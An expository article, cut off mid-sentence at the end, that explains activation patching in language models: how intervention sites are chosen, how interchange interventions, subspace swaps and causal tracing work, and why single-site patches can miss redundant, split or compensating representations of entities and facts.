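# Where to Intervene in a Language Model to Test How It Represents Entities and Facts

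## What an intervention site is and what patching it tests

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network's internal computation determine its output. A researcher runs a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) on one prompt, saves some of the numbers it computes, writes them into a run on a second prompt, and checks whether the prediction changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Since about 2020, researchers have used it to study where a model stores facts, such as which country a city is in.

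The intervention site is the part of the model's computation that the patch overwrites. The experimenter chooses this site when deciding which numbers to copy. Even a small model has thousands of possible sites, and testing the same question at different sites can give different answers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A competent model completes the prompt "Vienna is in the country of" with "Austria". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If it cuts "Vienna" in two, the prompt has seven tokens: "Vie", "nna", "is", "in", "the", "country" and "of". "nna" is the last entity token, the final token of the entity's name. The words from "is" to "of" are the relation words, which determine which fact about Vienna the model should give. "Of" is also the final prompt token, and the model produces its answer at that position.

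Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write each layer's update as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update for layer ℓ and position i is

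h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + attention(ℓ, i) + MLP(ℓ, i)

where h(ℓ, i) is the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ. So the vector at "nna" after layer 20 is the token's initial vector plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks of twenty layers have added there.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head computes a "query" at the receiving position and a "key" at every position it can draw from. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position. The head then adds a weighted sum of information from these positions. A head can draw only from the current position and earlier ones, so information moves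 only from left to right (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026).

The vector at "nna" in "Vienna" depends on "Vie" and "nna" but not on any later token, so it is the same whether the prompt continues with "is in the country of" or "is famous for its". It may hold many facts about Vienna, but it cannot hold the information that the country is the fact needed to complete this prompt.

The model computes its prediction from the last layer's vector at the final prompt token, "of". Any information about Vienna that it uses must therefore reach "of" through attention, either directly or through the positions in between. Once attention has copied that information from "nna" to later positions, overwriting "nna" no longer changes the prediction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) shows this pattern in OLMo-2-13B, an open model, on prompts where the model is told who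 saw whom and must then name the one who did the seeing. When one token was patched at one layer at a time, the subject mattered in early layers and the final token in late ones.

### Copying a vector from one prompt to another

Let "Vienna is in the country of" be the base prompt, the one whose processing the experimenter alters. Let "Paris is in the country of" be the source prompt, which supplies the replacement. The experimenter runs the model on the source prompt and saves the vector at the last entity token after some layer, say the tenth. Then the model runs on the base prompt as far as layer 10, the saved vector takes the place of the one at "nna", and the remaining layers run as usual on the altered state. In symbols:

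h_base(ℓ, i) ← h_source(ℓ, j)

Here i is the position of "nna" and j is the position of the source's last entity token. If "Paris" is a single token, i is 2 and j is 1, and the experimenter matches the positions by their role as the last entity token. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) avoids the mismatch by swapping only names of equal token length.

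If the model now answers "France", the patch has carried over whatever distinguishes Paris from Vienna for this purpose. Many patches only shift the balance, so researchers also measure the effect on a scale. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a candidate next token, and the difference here is the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Austria". The patching effect is

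(patched − base) / (source − base)

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when the model behaves as it does on the source prompt. With invented numbers: if the difference is −4 on the Vienna prompt, +4 on the Paris prompt and +2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

A patch can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, count this as the method's advantage over ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros and so disturbs everything it carried. The Vienna and Paris prompts are both in English, both about a city and both completed by the name of a country. A swap between them leaves these shared features unchanged, so it can't show where the model represents them. If the source prompt had been "Vienna is on the continent of", a patch at "nna" would have replaced a vector with an identical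 copy, because the relation words come after "nna" and can't affect its vector.

### Testing a causal hypothesis

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that "activation patching" also covers interventions that insert zeros or noise. An interchange intervention is a narrower kind in which the new value comes from a source prompt and the experimenter compares the result with what a causal hypothesis about the model predicts.

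The predicted output can differ from the source run's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), with sum 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with sum 15. If the location carries x + y, copying its content from the source run into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the location made no difference, and an output of 15 would mean that it also carried z.

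Researchers score a hypothesis by repeating such swaps over many pairs of prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the hypothesis's prediction. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with addition. A model that carries the one should complete "17+25=" with 42. If researchers copy in the carry from "30+47=", where there is nothing to carry, the hypothesis predicts 32, which is the right answer to neither sum. Mueller and colleagues leave out prompts that the model gets wrong without any intervention, since a failed swap on those prompts would mean little. The score also needs a baseline, because guessing gives 50% on a task with two equally common answers.

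The simplest hypothesis for the Vienna prompt is that the model uses one intermediate variable, the city, to derive the country. If the vector at "nna" in layer 10 carries the city, the swap should produce "France". A stricter hypothesis is that part of the vector carries only the country. Swapping that part should then change "Austria" to "France" but leave "German" as the completion of "People in Vienna speak". The RAVEL benchmark tests for this kind of selectivity. Replacing the whole vector cannot achieve it, because that changes the language along with the country.

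### Swapping part of a vector

A subspace is a set of directions within an activation vector that an experimenter can overwrite while leaving the rest alone. *ReFT* (2024) gives the operation as

h ← h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, where r is the number of directions to swap and d is the number of entries in the activation vector. Its rows are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Multiplying a vector by R gives its coordinates along those r directions, so the bracket is the difference between source and base in those coordinates only. Multiplying by Rᵀ, which is R with its rows and columns exchanged, turns that difference back into a vector with d entries, which the formula adds to the base vector. When r equals d, the formula replaces the whole vector.

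For example, let h_base be (1, 3), let h_source be (5, 1), and let R have the single row (1/√2, 1/√2), so Rh is proportional to the sum of h's two entries. The formula gives (2, 4). The entries now sum to 6, as in the source, though neither was copied from it, and the first minus the second is still −2, as in the base.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding the right R. DAS keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts R step by step so that, after a swap, the model more often gives the answer that the causal hypothesis predicts.

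A small example shows why DAS searches for a rotation instead of patching individual neurons. A network with two hidden neurons outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1, but its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each input is spread across both neurons. Suppose the network is run on (0, 1), with the first neuron's value copied from a run on (1, 1). If that neuron held the first input, the output would change to "true", but it stays "false". Rotating the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees and swapping the first coordinate there gives the expected output every time. On a harder task, which asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way (both matching or both not), DAS reached 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for the best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search.

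Results on language models are often less clear-cut. Mueller and colleagues found that swapping the best DAS subspace for the carry in two-digit addition gave the predicted output in 65% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Producing an answer and destroying one

A patch can succeed as a test of sufficiency or of necessity. In a sufficiency test, the experimenter checks whether patching a site alone can produce the source prompt's answer or restore one that the model has lost. Causal tracing, an early and influential experiment on factual recall, is a sufficiency test. In a necessity test, the experimenter checks whether disrupting the site destroys the correct answer. With Vienna and Paris, a single swap can serve as either test, depending on whether the experimenter counts the appearance of "France" or the disappearance of "Austria". If the model answers "Hungary", the site passes the necessity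 test but fails the sufficiency test.

A component can pass the sufficiency test and fail the necessity test, or the reverse, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. In the first, the output appears when either component A or component B is intact. Restoring either one brings the output back, so both pass the sufficiency test. Disrupting either one changes nothing because the other still produces the output, so both fail the necessity test. In the second circuit, the output requires both A and B. Disrupting either one removes the output, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so both pass the necessity test and fail the sufficiency test. A researcher who runs only one kind of test will therefore miss components in one of the two circuits.

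Published scores need careful reading because the direction that indicates importance can depend on the test. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scales both tests so that 1 matches the intact run's behaviour and 0 matches the corrupted run's. On this scale, a high sufficiency score or a low necessity score indicates an important component.

### Reading information and using it

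An easier way to look for Vienna's country in a vector is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations at one site. If a probe trained on many cities predicts "Austria" from the vector at "nna", the vector contains enough information to work out the country.

Even if a probe can predict a city's country from the vector at some layer, the model may not compute the country at that layer, and later layers may not use it. The vector might only identify the city, and a flexible enough probe could learn which country each city is in. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing either, according to Barez and colleagues.

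The gap shows up in real models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, which are directions in the activations that a separate network had learned. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

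Probing thus measures what an outside observer can decode, while intervening measures what changes the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a successful intervention shows that changing a site changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but does not rule out other sites having the same effect.

### Kinds of site

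The patches described so far replace all or part of a residual stream vector. Experimenters also patch individual components and the connections between them.

| Site | What the patch replaces in the Vienna run |
|---|---|
| Whole vector | The residual stream at one position after one layer, such as "nna" after layer 10 |
| Subspace | Chosen directions of that vector |
| Attention head output | What one head adds at one position, such as what it brings from "nna" to "of" |
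| MLP output | What one layer's MLP block adds at one position |
| Connection | One component's output as a single later component receives it; all others receive the base value |
| Set | Several of these at once, such as "Vie" and "nna" together, or "nna" at layers 5 to 10 |

These sites support different conclusions. The residual stream after layer 10 combines the outputs of all the layers up to that point, so a successful whole-vector patch there shows that the information is present by layer 10. Researchers can test which layer added it by patching the MLP and attention outputs separately. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole vectors, then patching finer components, and patching connections last.

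Researchers have to choose which sets of sites to test because there are too many to test all of them. Seven tokens and 32 layers make 224 whole-vector sites, which a computer can test one by one, but the number of possible sets of these sites has 68 digits. Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched only the one token that the language model BERT uses for classification, partly because a rotation matrix covering all the tokens would have been too large.

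Studies of entities and facts usually patch the last entity token, one layer at a time, because that token ("nna" in "Vienna") is the first position at which the model has the whole name. Zhang and Nanda trace the idea to the causal tracing work, which located factual recall in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. They treat it as a hypothesis to re-examine, while other work tends to assume it. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, teaches that if the output does not change, the model encoded the information somewhere else. But the model might keep part of what identifies Vienna at "Vie", or attention might have copied it to "is" and "country" before the patched layer, so an unchanged output does not rule out that "nna" encodes the information too.

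## How a test at one site can miss what a model represents

An experimenter might patch "nna" at one layer after another and find that the model still outputs "Austria". This can happen even when "nna" encodes the country. Suppose a toy model has three positions, each holding −1 if the prompt is about Vienna and +1 if it is about Paris. The model adds the three numbers and outputs "Austria" if the sum is negative and "France" if it is positive.

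| Change to the Vienna run | Values | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | Austria |
| Copy one position from the Paris run | +1, −1, −1 | −1 | Austria |
| Set one position to zero | 0, −1, −1 | −2 | Austria |
| Copy two positions from the Paris run | +1, +1, −1 | +1 | France |

Each of the three positions fails both tests when tested alone. It fails the sufficiency test because copying it doesn't produce "France", and the necessity test because zeroing it doesn't remove "Austria". All three positions carry the country, but an experimenter who tested them only one at a time would conclude that none of them does.

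Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that patching components one at a time will systematically miss causes that duplicate one another. Philosophers call such duplication overdetermination. Mueller borrows an example from the literature on causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock alone would have been enough, so neither throw was necessary.

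How much a test misses depends on what the experimenter measures. If the sum is the logit difference between "France" and "Austria", copying one position moves it from −3 to −1. That is a patching effect of 2/6, or 0.33, so the experimenter can see that position's contribution even though the answer stays the same. But if a later layer clips the sum to between −1 and +1, the score is −1 both before and after the patch, and the effect is 0. Mueller grants that causes in a neural network usually add up, as in the unclipped version, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

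### Split names and late patches

A model might also divide information between tokens instead of repeating it. For example, "Vie" and "nna" could each hold one binary digit, and the model could look up the country from the pair: 00 is Austria, 01 is Hungary, 10 is Spain and 11 is Portugal. The source prompt is about Lisbon, split into "Lis" and "bon", with the code 11. Copying only the second digit into the Vienna prompt gives 01, and the model answers "Hungary". Copying only the first gives 10, and the model answers "Spain", so getting "Portugal" requires copying both.

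An experimenter who counts only answers of "Portugal" will record 0% for each token, the same score as in the three-position model. The wrong answers distinguish the two cases, because redundant copies leave the answer as "Austria", while a split code produces a hybrid that belongs to neither prompt. Recording the model's output after a failed patch is therefore useful.

A patch can also be applied at too late a layer, after attention has copied the country from "nna" to later positions. In a real example, *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged activations between the versions of a model before and after further training to find which positions carry the difference. From layer 14 onward, exchanging activations at the tokens of the text under discussion had no effect in either direction, and the positions after the text carried the difference. Below layer 12, exchanging all positions had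 the clearest effect. Patching only the instruction before the text from the further-trained version into the original transferred 34–48% of the difference at layers 6 to 10.

Trying every layer doesn't always solve this, because sometimes no single layer gives a clean swap. Suppose "nna" takes in information from "Vie" over layers 1 to 6, but heads begin copying from "nna" to later positions in layer 4. After a patch at layer 3, "nna" still takes in the rest from the base prompt's "Vie". By layer 6, later positions already hold some information about Vienna, which a patch to "nna" leaves in place.

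When patching a single layer has no effect, the relevant computation may be spread over many components, or it may sit in one place that the protocol failed to detect. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found no effect from patching single layers in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, and leaves both explanations open. It proposes patching several consecutive layers together, or chosen subspaces, to distinguish between them.

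### Sites where a patch always works

Patching more positions seems the obvious remedy, but taken far enough it guarantees success. The layers after layer ℓ receive nothing except the residual stream at that layer, so the prediction is a fixed function of those vectors:

prediction = F(h(ℓ, 1), h(ℓ, 2), …, h(ℓ, n))

If the experimenter replaces all n vectors with those from a source prompt of the same length, the function receives the same input as in the source run and returns the same next token. "Lisbon is in the country of" also has seven tokens, so patching from it produces "Portugal" at layers 1, 10 and 31. A seven-token question about arithmetic would work just as well as the source prompt, so the result doesn't show where the model represents a city.

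The final prompt token at the last layer is another such site, since copying its vector always copies the answer. A few layers earlier, a patch can fail, but the vector may already encode "Portugal" as the word to output. In that case, a successful patch transfers the answer rather than a representation of the entity.

Some published results show this pattern. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) patches a transformer that makes predictions about rows of a table. With one row to predict, patching fully restored the correct output only at the last of 265 positions. The paper rightly treats this as a check that the method works. With 64 rows to predict, patching any one of the 328 positions restored little, because the score then averaged over all 64 predictions.

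A coding error can create the same effect, so full recovery at an implausibly early layer is a reason to check the code. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, patches to the model StableLM-2 1.6B appeared to recover the full effect at every layer, even the earliest. On control prompts, the recovery score reached 1.38, where 1 is full recovery. The code had misidentified the layer it took activations from, so every patch injected information from near the end of the network.

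Wide patches are more informative when they replace one component's output instead of the whole residual stream, because the rest of the vector still comes from the base prompt and success is not automatic. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched individual attention and MLP outputs at all 34 token positions at once. Layer 18 had shown no effect in the single-position patches but became prominent in these. The paper attributes this to small contributions from the layer's attention block at several positions, each too weak to notice alone.

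### How many sites there are

Between one position and all of them lie a great many sets. Take a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens:

| What the experimenter tests | Number of patches |
|---|---|
| Every single position at every layer | 32 × 20 = 640 |
| Every pair of these sites | 640 × 639 / 2 = 204,480 |
| Every non-empty set of positions at one layer | 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 |

At 100 patches a second, testing the single sites takes about six seconds, the pairs of sites 34 minutes, and the position sets at one layer almost three hours. These times are for one pair of prompts, and a study may use hundreds of prompt pairs.

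Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It starts with the best single site, then repeatedly adds whichever site helps most. This works in the unclipped three-position model because the first patch already changes the logit difference. In the clipped version, every first patch has an effect of 0, so the search has no basis for choosing the first site.

Searching in the other direction avoids that problem. The experimenter patches all three positions, which gives "France", and then restores them one at a time. The answer is still "France" after the first restoration (sum +1) but changes after the second (sum −1), so patching two positions is enough. Which two the search finds depends on the order of restoration.

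An exhaustive test is feasible for small groups of components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) ablates every subset of a group of neurons to find out how much of the group a task needs and whether separate parts of the group can each perform it. The paper also found that two ablation methods, zeroing neurons and replacing their values with ones from other inputs, "disagree completely" about the same neurons. So even the result of an exhaustive search over sites depends on the replacement values.

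### Few-shot tasks in Llama-3.2-3B

A few-shot prompt gives the model several worked examples of a task, called demonstrations, followed by a new input, called the query. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) used such prompts to investigate where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, represents the task. Each prompt had five demonstrations of one of eight tasks, such as capitalising a word ("cat" becomes "CAT") or repeating it ("cat" becomes "cat cat"). A patch counts as a transfer if the model performs the source prompt's task on the query. For example, a patch from a capitalising prompt transfers if the model answers "CAT" to the query "cat" after five demonstrations of repeating.

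Cheng and Zhang first trained probes to identify the task from one token's vector. The probes were 100% accurate at the last demonstration token from layer 4 onward, and their accuracy at the first token of the query peaked at 83% in layer 12. Patching either token never transferred the task at any of the 28 layers. The model didn't need the last demonstration token either. When Cheng and Zhang replaced its vector at layer 14 with zeros or random numbers, the model's accuracy stayed at 100%.

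Patching all the demonstration tokens together at layer 8 transferred the task in 96% of 50 trials. Patching only the outputs of the demonstrations ("CAT") gave 94%, and patching only their inputs ("cat") gave 0%. So the gain did not come merely from overwriting more of the prompt.

The 96% is for one pair of tasks, with capitalising as the source and repeating as the target. Cheng and Zhang report a mean of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs, but the values in their full table of all-demonstration patches average about 12%. Only seven pairs reached 50%, and they all came from four tasks: capitalising a word, repeating it, counting its letters and doubling a number. A wide patch can therefore succeed where patches at two single positions fail, but it also failed for most pairs of tasks.

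Some of these failures may come from the patch itself. Cheng and Zhang averaged vectors, position by position, over ten prompts with different words instead of copying them from one prompt. At an early layer, this average blends ten unrelated words, which may partly explain why transfer was only 5% at layer 0 and 15% at layer 4. Cheng and Zhang themselves suggest that the task representation is not yet complete at those layers. Transfer also declined after layer 8, to 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. They propose that the task information has already reached the query from the demonstrations by then, as in the late patch at "nna".

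They also varied the number of output tokens that they patched, averaging over three pairs of tasks that transfer well:

| Output tokens patched at layer 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Cheng and Zhang conclude that each output position contributes necessary information, but that seems too strong because the model did without the last demonstration token. A vote like the one in the three-position model fits both findings better, because a few patched tokens can't outweigh the rest and losing one token changes nothing. With 19 tokens, a simple majority vote would flip once ten were patched. The measured transfer at ten was only 10%, so the threshold must usually be higher. The experiment has no data between ten and all 19.

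This also does not settle whether the causes are redundant in Mueller's strict sense. Cheng and Zhang scored the model's generated text, not its logits, so patching one token may have moved the logits towards the source task without changing the output, as in the unclipped toy model.

They also report that the query is necessary, because adding noise to its first token at layers 0 to 14 cut accuracy by 53–100%. But that token is the start of the word the model must transform, so destroying it would ruin the answer even if it held no information about the task.

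### Task vectors at the final prompt token

Cheng and Zhang describe their result as a failure of single-position intervention in general, but their tables cover the last demonstration token and the first query token at every layer, and a separator token at layer 14. The tables do not include the final prompt token, the position from which earlier work had transferred tasks.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced the query, "Corn", with a dummy such as "Plum" and saved the vector at the final arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without demonstrations and patched in the saved vector at the arrow. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the patched models kept about 80–90% of their accuracy with demonstrations. Accuracy was 10–20% with neither demonstrations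 nor the patch. On naming a country's capital, LLaMA 13B scored 86% with demonstrations, 84% with the patch and 17% with neither.

The dummy query prevents a patch at a late site from succeeding just by carrying over the finished answer. If the patched vector held only the answer for "Plum", the model would give a plum's colour for corn. To get "Yellow", the vector has to carry information about the task that the model can apply to a new word.

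Hendel and colleagues also ran a test close to Cheng and Zhang's. The prompt demonstrated one task, and they patched in a single vector for another task at the final prompt token. On three pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector instead of the demonstrations in 77%, 78% and 95% of cases.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified some of the components that bring the task to that token. They gave the model demonstrations with shuffled answers, so that it could not infer the task. Then they replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average over intact prompts, and measured how far this restored the right answer. The few heads with the largest effects attended mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations at the final prompt token. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of these heads, ten of them in GPT-J, into a single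 function vector. Adding it at the final token of a prompt without demonstrations raised accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B.

These results are consistent if information about the task is spread over the demonstration outputs in early layers and attention heads then gather it at the final prompt token. Cheng and Zhang instead propose that function vectors work because averaging over many prompts captures distributed information. But Hendel and colleagues took each task vector from a single prompt. The studies' choice of different tokens is the simpler explanation, though they also used different models.

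*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens directly in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. The prompts had lines beginning "Q:" and "A:". Once the model had seen an example, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly at every one of these formatting tokens. Patching restored the task reliably only from the colon after "A", just before the answer. At the other formatting tokens, the success rate was close to zero for most tasks. A researcher who patched only the "Q" would have found, much as Cheng and Zhang did, that the probe worked almost perfectly but patching rarely worked.

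The colon was the best token, but on two of 14 simple tasks (counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words), its vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model reached with 32 examples. When a prompt chained different tasks together, the colon's vector carried only the first task. Patching the commas before the later answers did not fully restore the later tasks, and Li and colleagues suggest that the colon and the commas hold them jointly. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise notes that combining activations from several arrows and several layers improves task vectors.

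### Components that compensate for one another

In the three-position model, every copy is always active, but some components in language models contribute only after another has failed. This is an example of preemption. In Mueller's version of the bottle story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown hers.

The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". The model should answer "Anna", and attention heads called name movers copy that name to the end of the prompt. When researchers disable the name movers, backup heads that previously did little take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this with the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, which is 2.57 in the intact model. Disabling the three main name movers lowers it by only 0.28.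 Disabling them together with the backups, eleven heads in all, lowers it by 1.30. That is about twice the sum of the effects of disabling each head separately, which is 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the sum was close to the effect of disabling them together.

The effect also appears on factual prompts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed prompts such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. When they disabled layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Their simplest description of this is y = x + f, where y is the answer's score, x is the main component's contribution (normally u), and f is the backup's contribution, which is 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing. If u = 5, the score is 5 both before the intervention (5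 + 0) and after it (0 + 5).

Compensation in real models is only partial. In Chinchilla's middle layers, it made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit, and some of that recovery came from a second mechanism. Late MLP blocks normally lower the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less when attention promoted that answer less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate for the loss of a single head on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

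Possibly 30% of this repair involves no backup component. Before computing its logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's length. A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which leaves the remaining contributions larger, including those to the correct answer.

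McGrath and colleagues saw compensation when they replaced activations with ones from other prompts, as did Rushing and Nanda, so it does not happen only with zeroing. Replacing one head's output in the Vienna prompt with its output in the Paris prompt could also trigger compensation.

Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean opposite directions). When they doubled one layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction of the missing addition, mostly in early layers. GPT-2 did not show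 this pattern, so the pattern can't account for GPT-2's backup heads. But an experimenter who patches a single layer's output in Llama 3 should expect the next layer to undo some of the change.

To test for preemption, researchers can start by disabling the components they have already found and then testing the rest again. Mueller also recommends injecting activations where they are normally absent, since a backup that is idle in the intact run may still be able to produce the answer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports alternative paths through the layers for retrieving facts. In contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the set of connections it had identified for telling living things from objects, ran the same search on what remained, and found no strong compact replacement. The paper notes that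 a larger or more diffuse backup could have escaped that search.

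## Restoring a corrupted subject in GPT-2 XL

The habit of patching the last entity token goes back to an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted the name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and looked for internal vectors that could restore the answer "Seattle". Some effective vectors were at the end of the prompt in late layers, as expected. Others were in the middle layers at the last token of the name, well before the model produces its answer. They then built a method for rewriting facts that acts at this token. Later editing methods kept using this token, as did much of the research on how models retrieve facts.

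### Three runs of one prompt

Meng and colleagues call the experiment causal tracing. In their terms, the Space Needle is the subject of the fact and Seattle is its object. The model processes the prompt three times.

In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt and the experimenter saves every vector. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the initial vectors of all the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors and usually stops the model from giving the correct answer. The third run starts from the same noise, but the experimenter restores the clean vector at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point from a mixture of one clean vector and many corrupted ones.

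Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring the vector raises it again. Causal tracing tests sufficiency, so it can't show that the model needs the restored site.

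Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten draws of noise per prompt. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points.

### Where the answer came back

| What the experimenter restores | Where | Average probability of the right answer | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
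| Nothing | – | 8.5% | 0 |
| One whole vector | Last entity token, layer 15 | 17.2% | 8.7 |
| Ten layers' MLP outputs | Last entity token, around layer 17 | 15.0% | 6.6 |
| Ten layers' attention outputs | Last entity token | 10.1% | 1.6 |
| Ten layers' attention outputs | Final prompt token, around layer 32 | 16.5% | 8.0 |

(The 17.2%, the 10.1% and the 8.0 follow from the paper's other figures by addition or subtraction.)

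Restoring a single vector at the last entity token thus recovered a little under half of what the noise had removed. The paper's appendix gives a score of 15.0% for this site instead of 17.2%. It gives the same 15.0% for the MLP outputs, so one of the two may be an error. Picking the best layer separately for each fact raises the average score at the last entity token to 19.5%.

The last three rows of the table require some caution. Restoring one layer's MLP or attention output alone generally had negligible effects, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once, from four below the stated layer to five above it. The MLP result "around layer 17" therefore covers layers 13 to 22. Only the whole-vector result comes from restoring a single layer, and that vector includes the summed output of every layer before it.

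A second experiment tested the role of the MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at the last entity token but froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such transition. They concluded that the middle MLP blocks turn a representation of the subject into facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the final prompt token. (Experiments that block attention between positions test the copying step directly.)

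The last entity token still stood out when Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after it. They tested this because the last entity token had been the last one with noise, which alone might have made it stand out. The pattern was broadly similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although early attention at the last entity token mattered more in those models. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, reproduced the main GPT-2 XL result with the same ten-layer windows.

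### Names that break the pattern

The last token matters little for some names, which the averages don't show. GPT-2 XL depends on "Windows", not "Player", to predict who makes Windows Media Player, and on "Mitsubishi" to place the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo. When it predicts where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is in "Madame". In one of the paper's detailed examples, restoring the vector at the name's last token even lowered the probability of the right answer.

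In some prompts, too, no single part of the name determines the answer. For a prompt about a musician's instrument, the model seems to have predicted the piano mainly from the word "performing".

In the first two cases, the first word of the name nearly determines the answer, so the rest of the name adds little. An experimenter who patched only "Electric" could easily conclude that GPT-2 XL doesn't represent where Mitsubishi Electric is based. Meng and colleagues report these exceptions, but others took their standard site from the paper's average results.

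### Noise or another subject

Corrupting a subject with noise gives the model vectors it never sees in training. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with a more natural method, replacing one subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token.

Corrupting the subject with noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping in a different subject did not produce a prominent one. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. Someone who had started with swapped subjects would have had much less reason to single out the middle MLP blocks.

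The measure of success affected which token stood out. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at the last entity token and divided them by the same sum for the middle tokens of the name:

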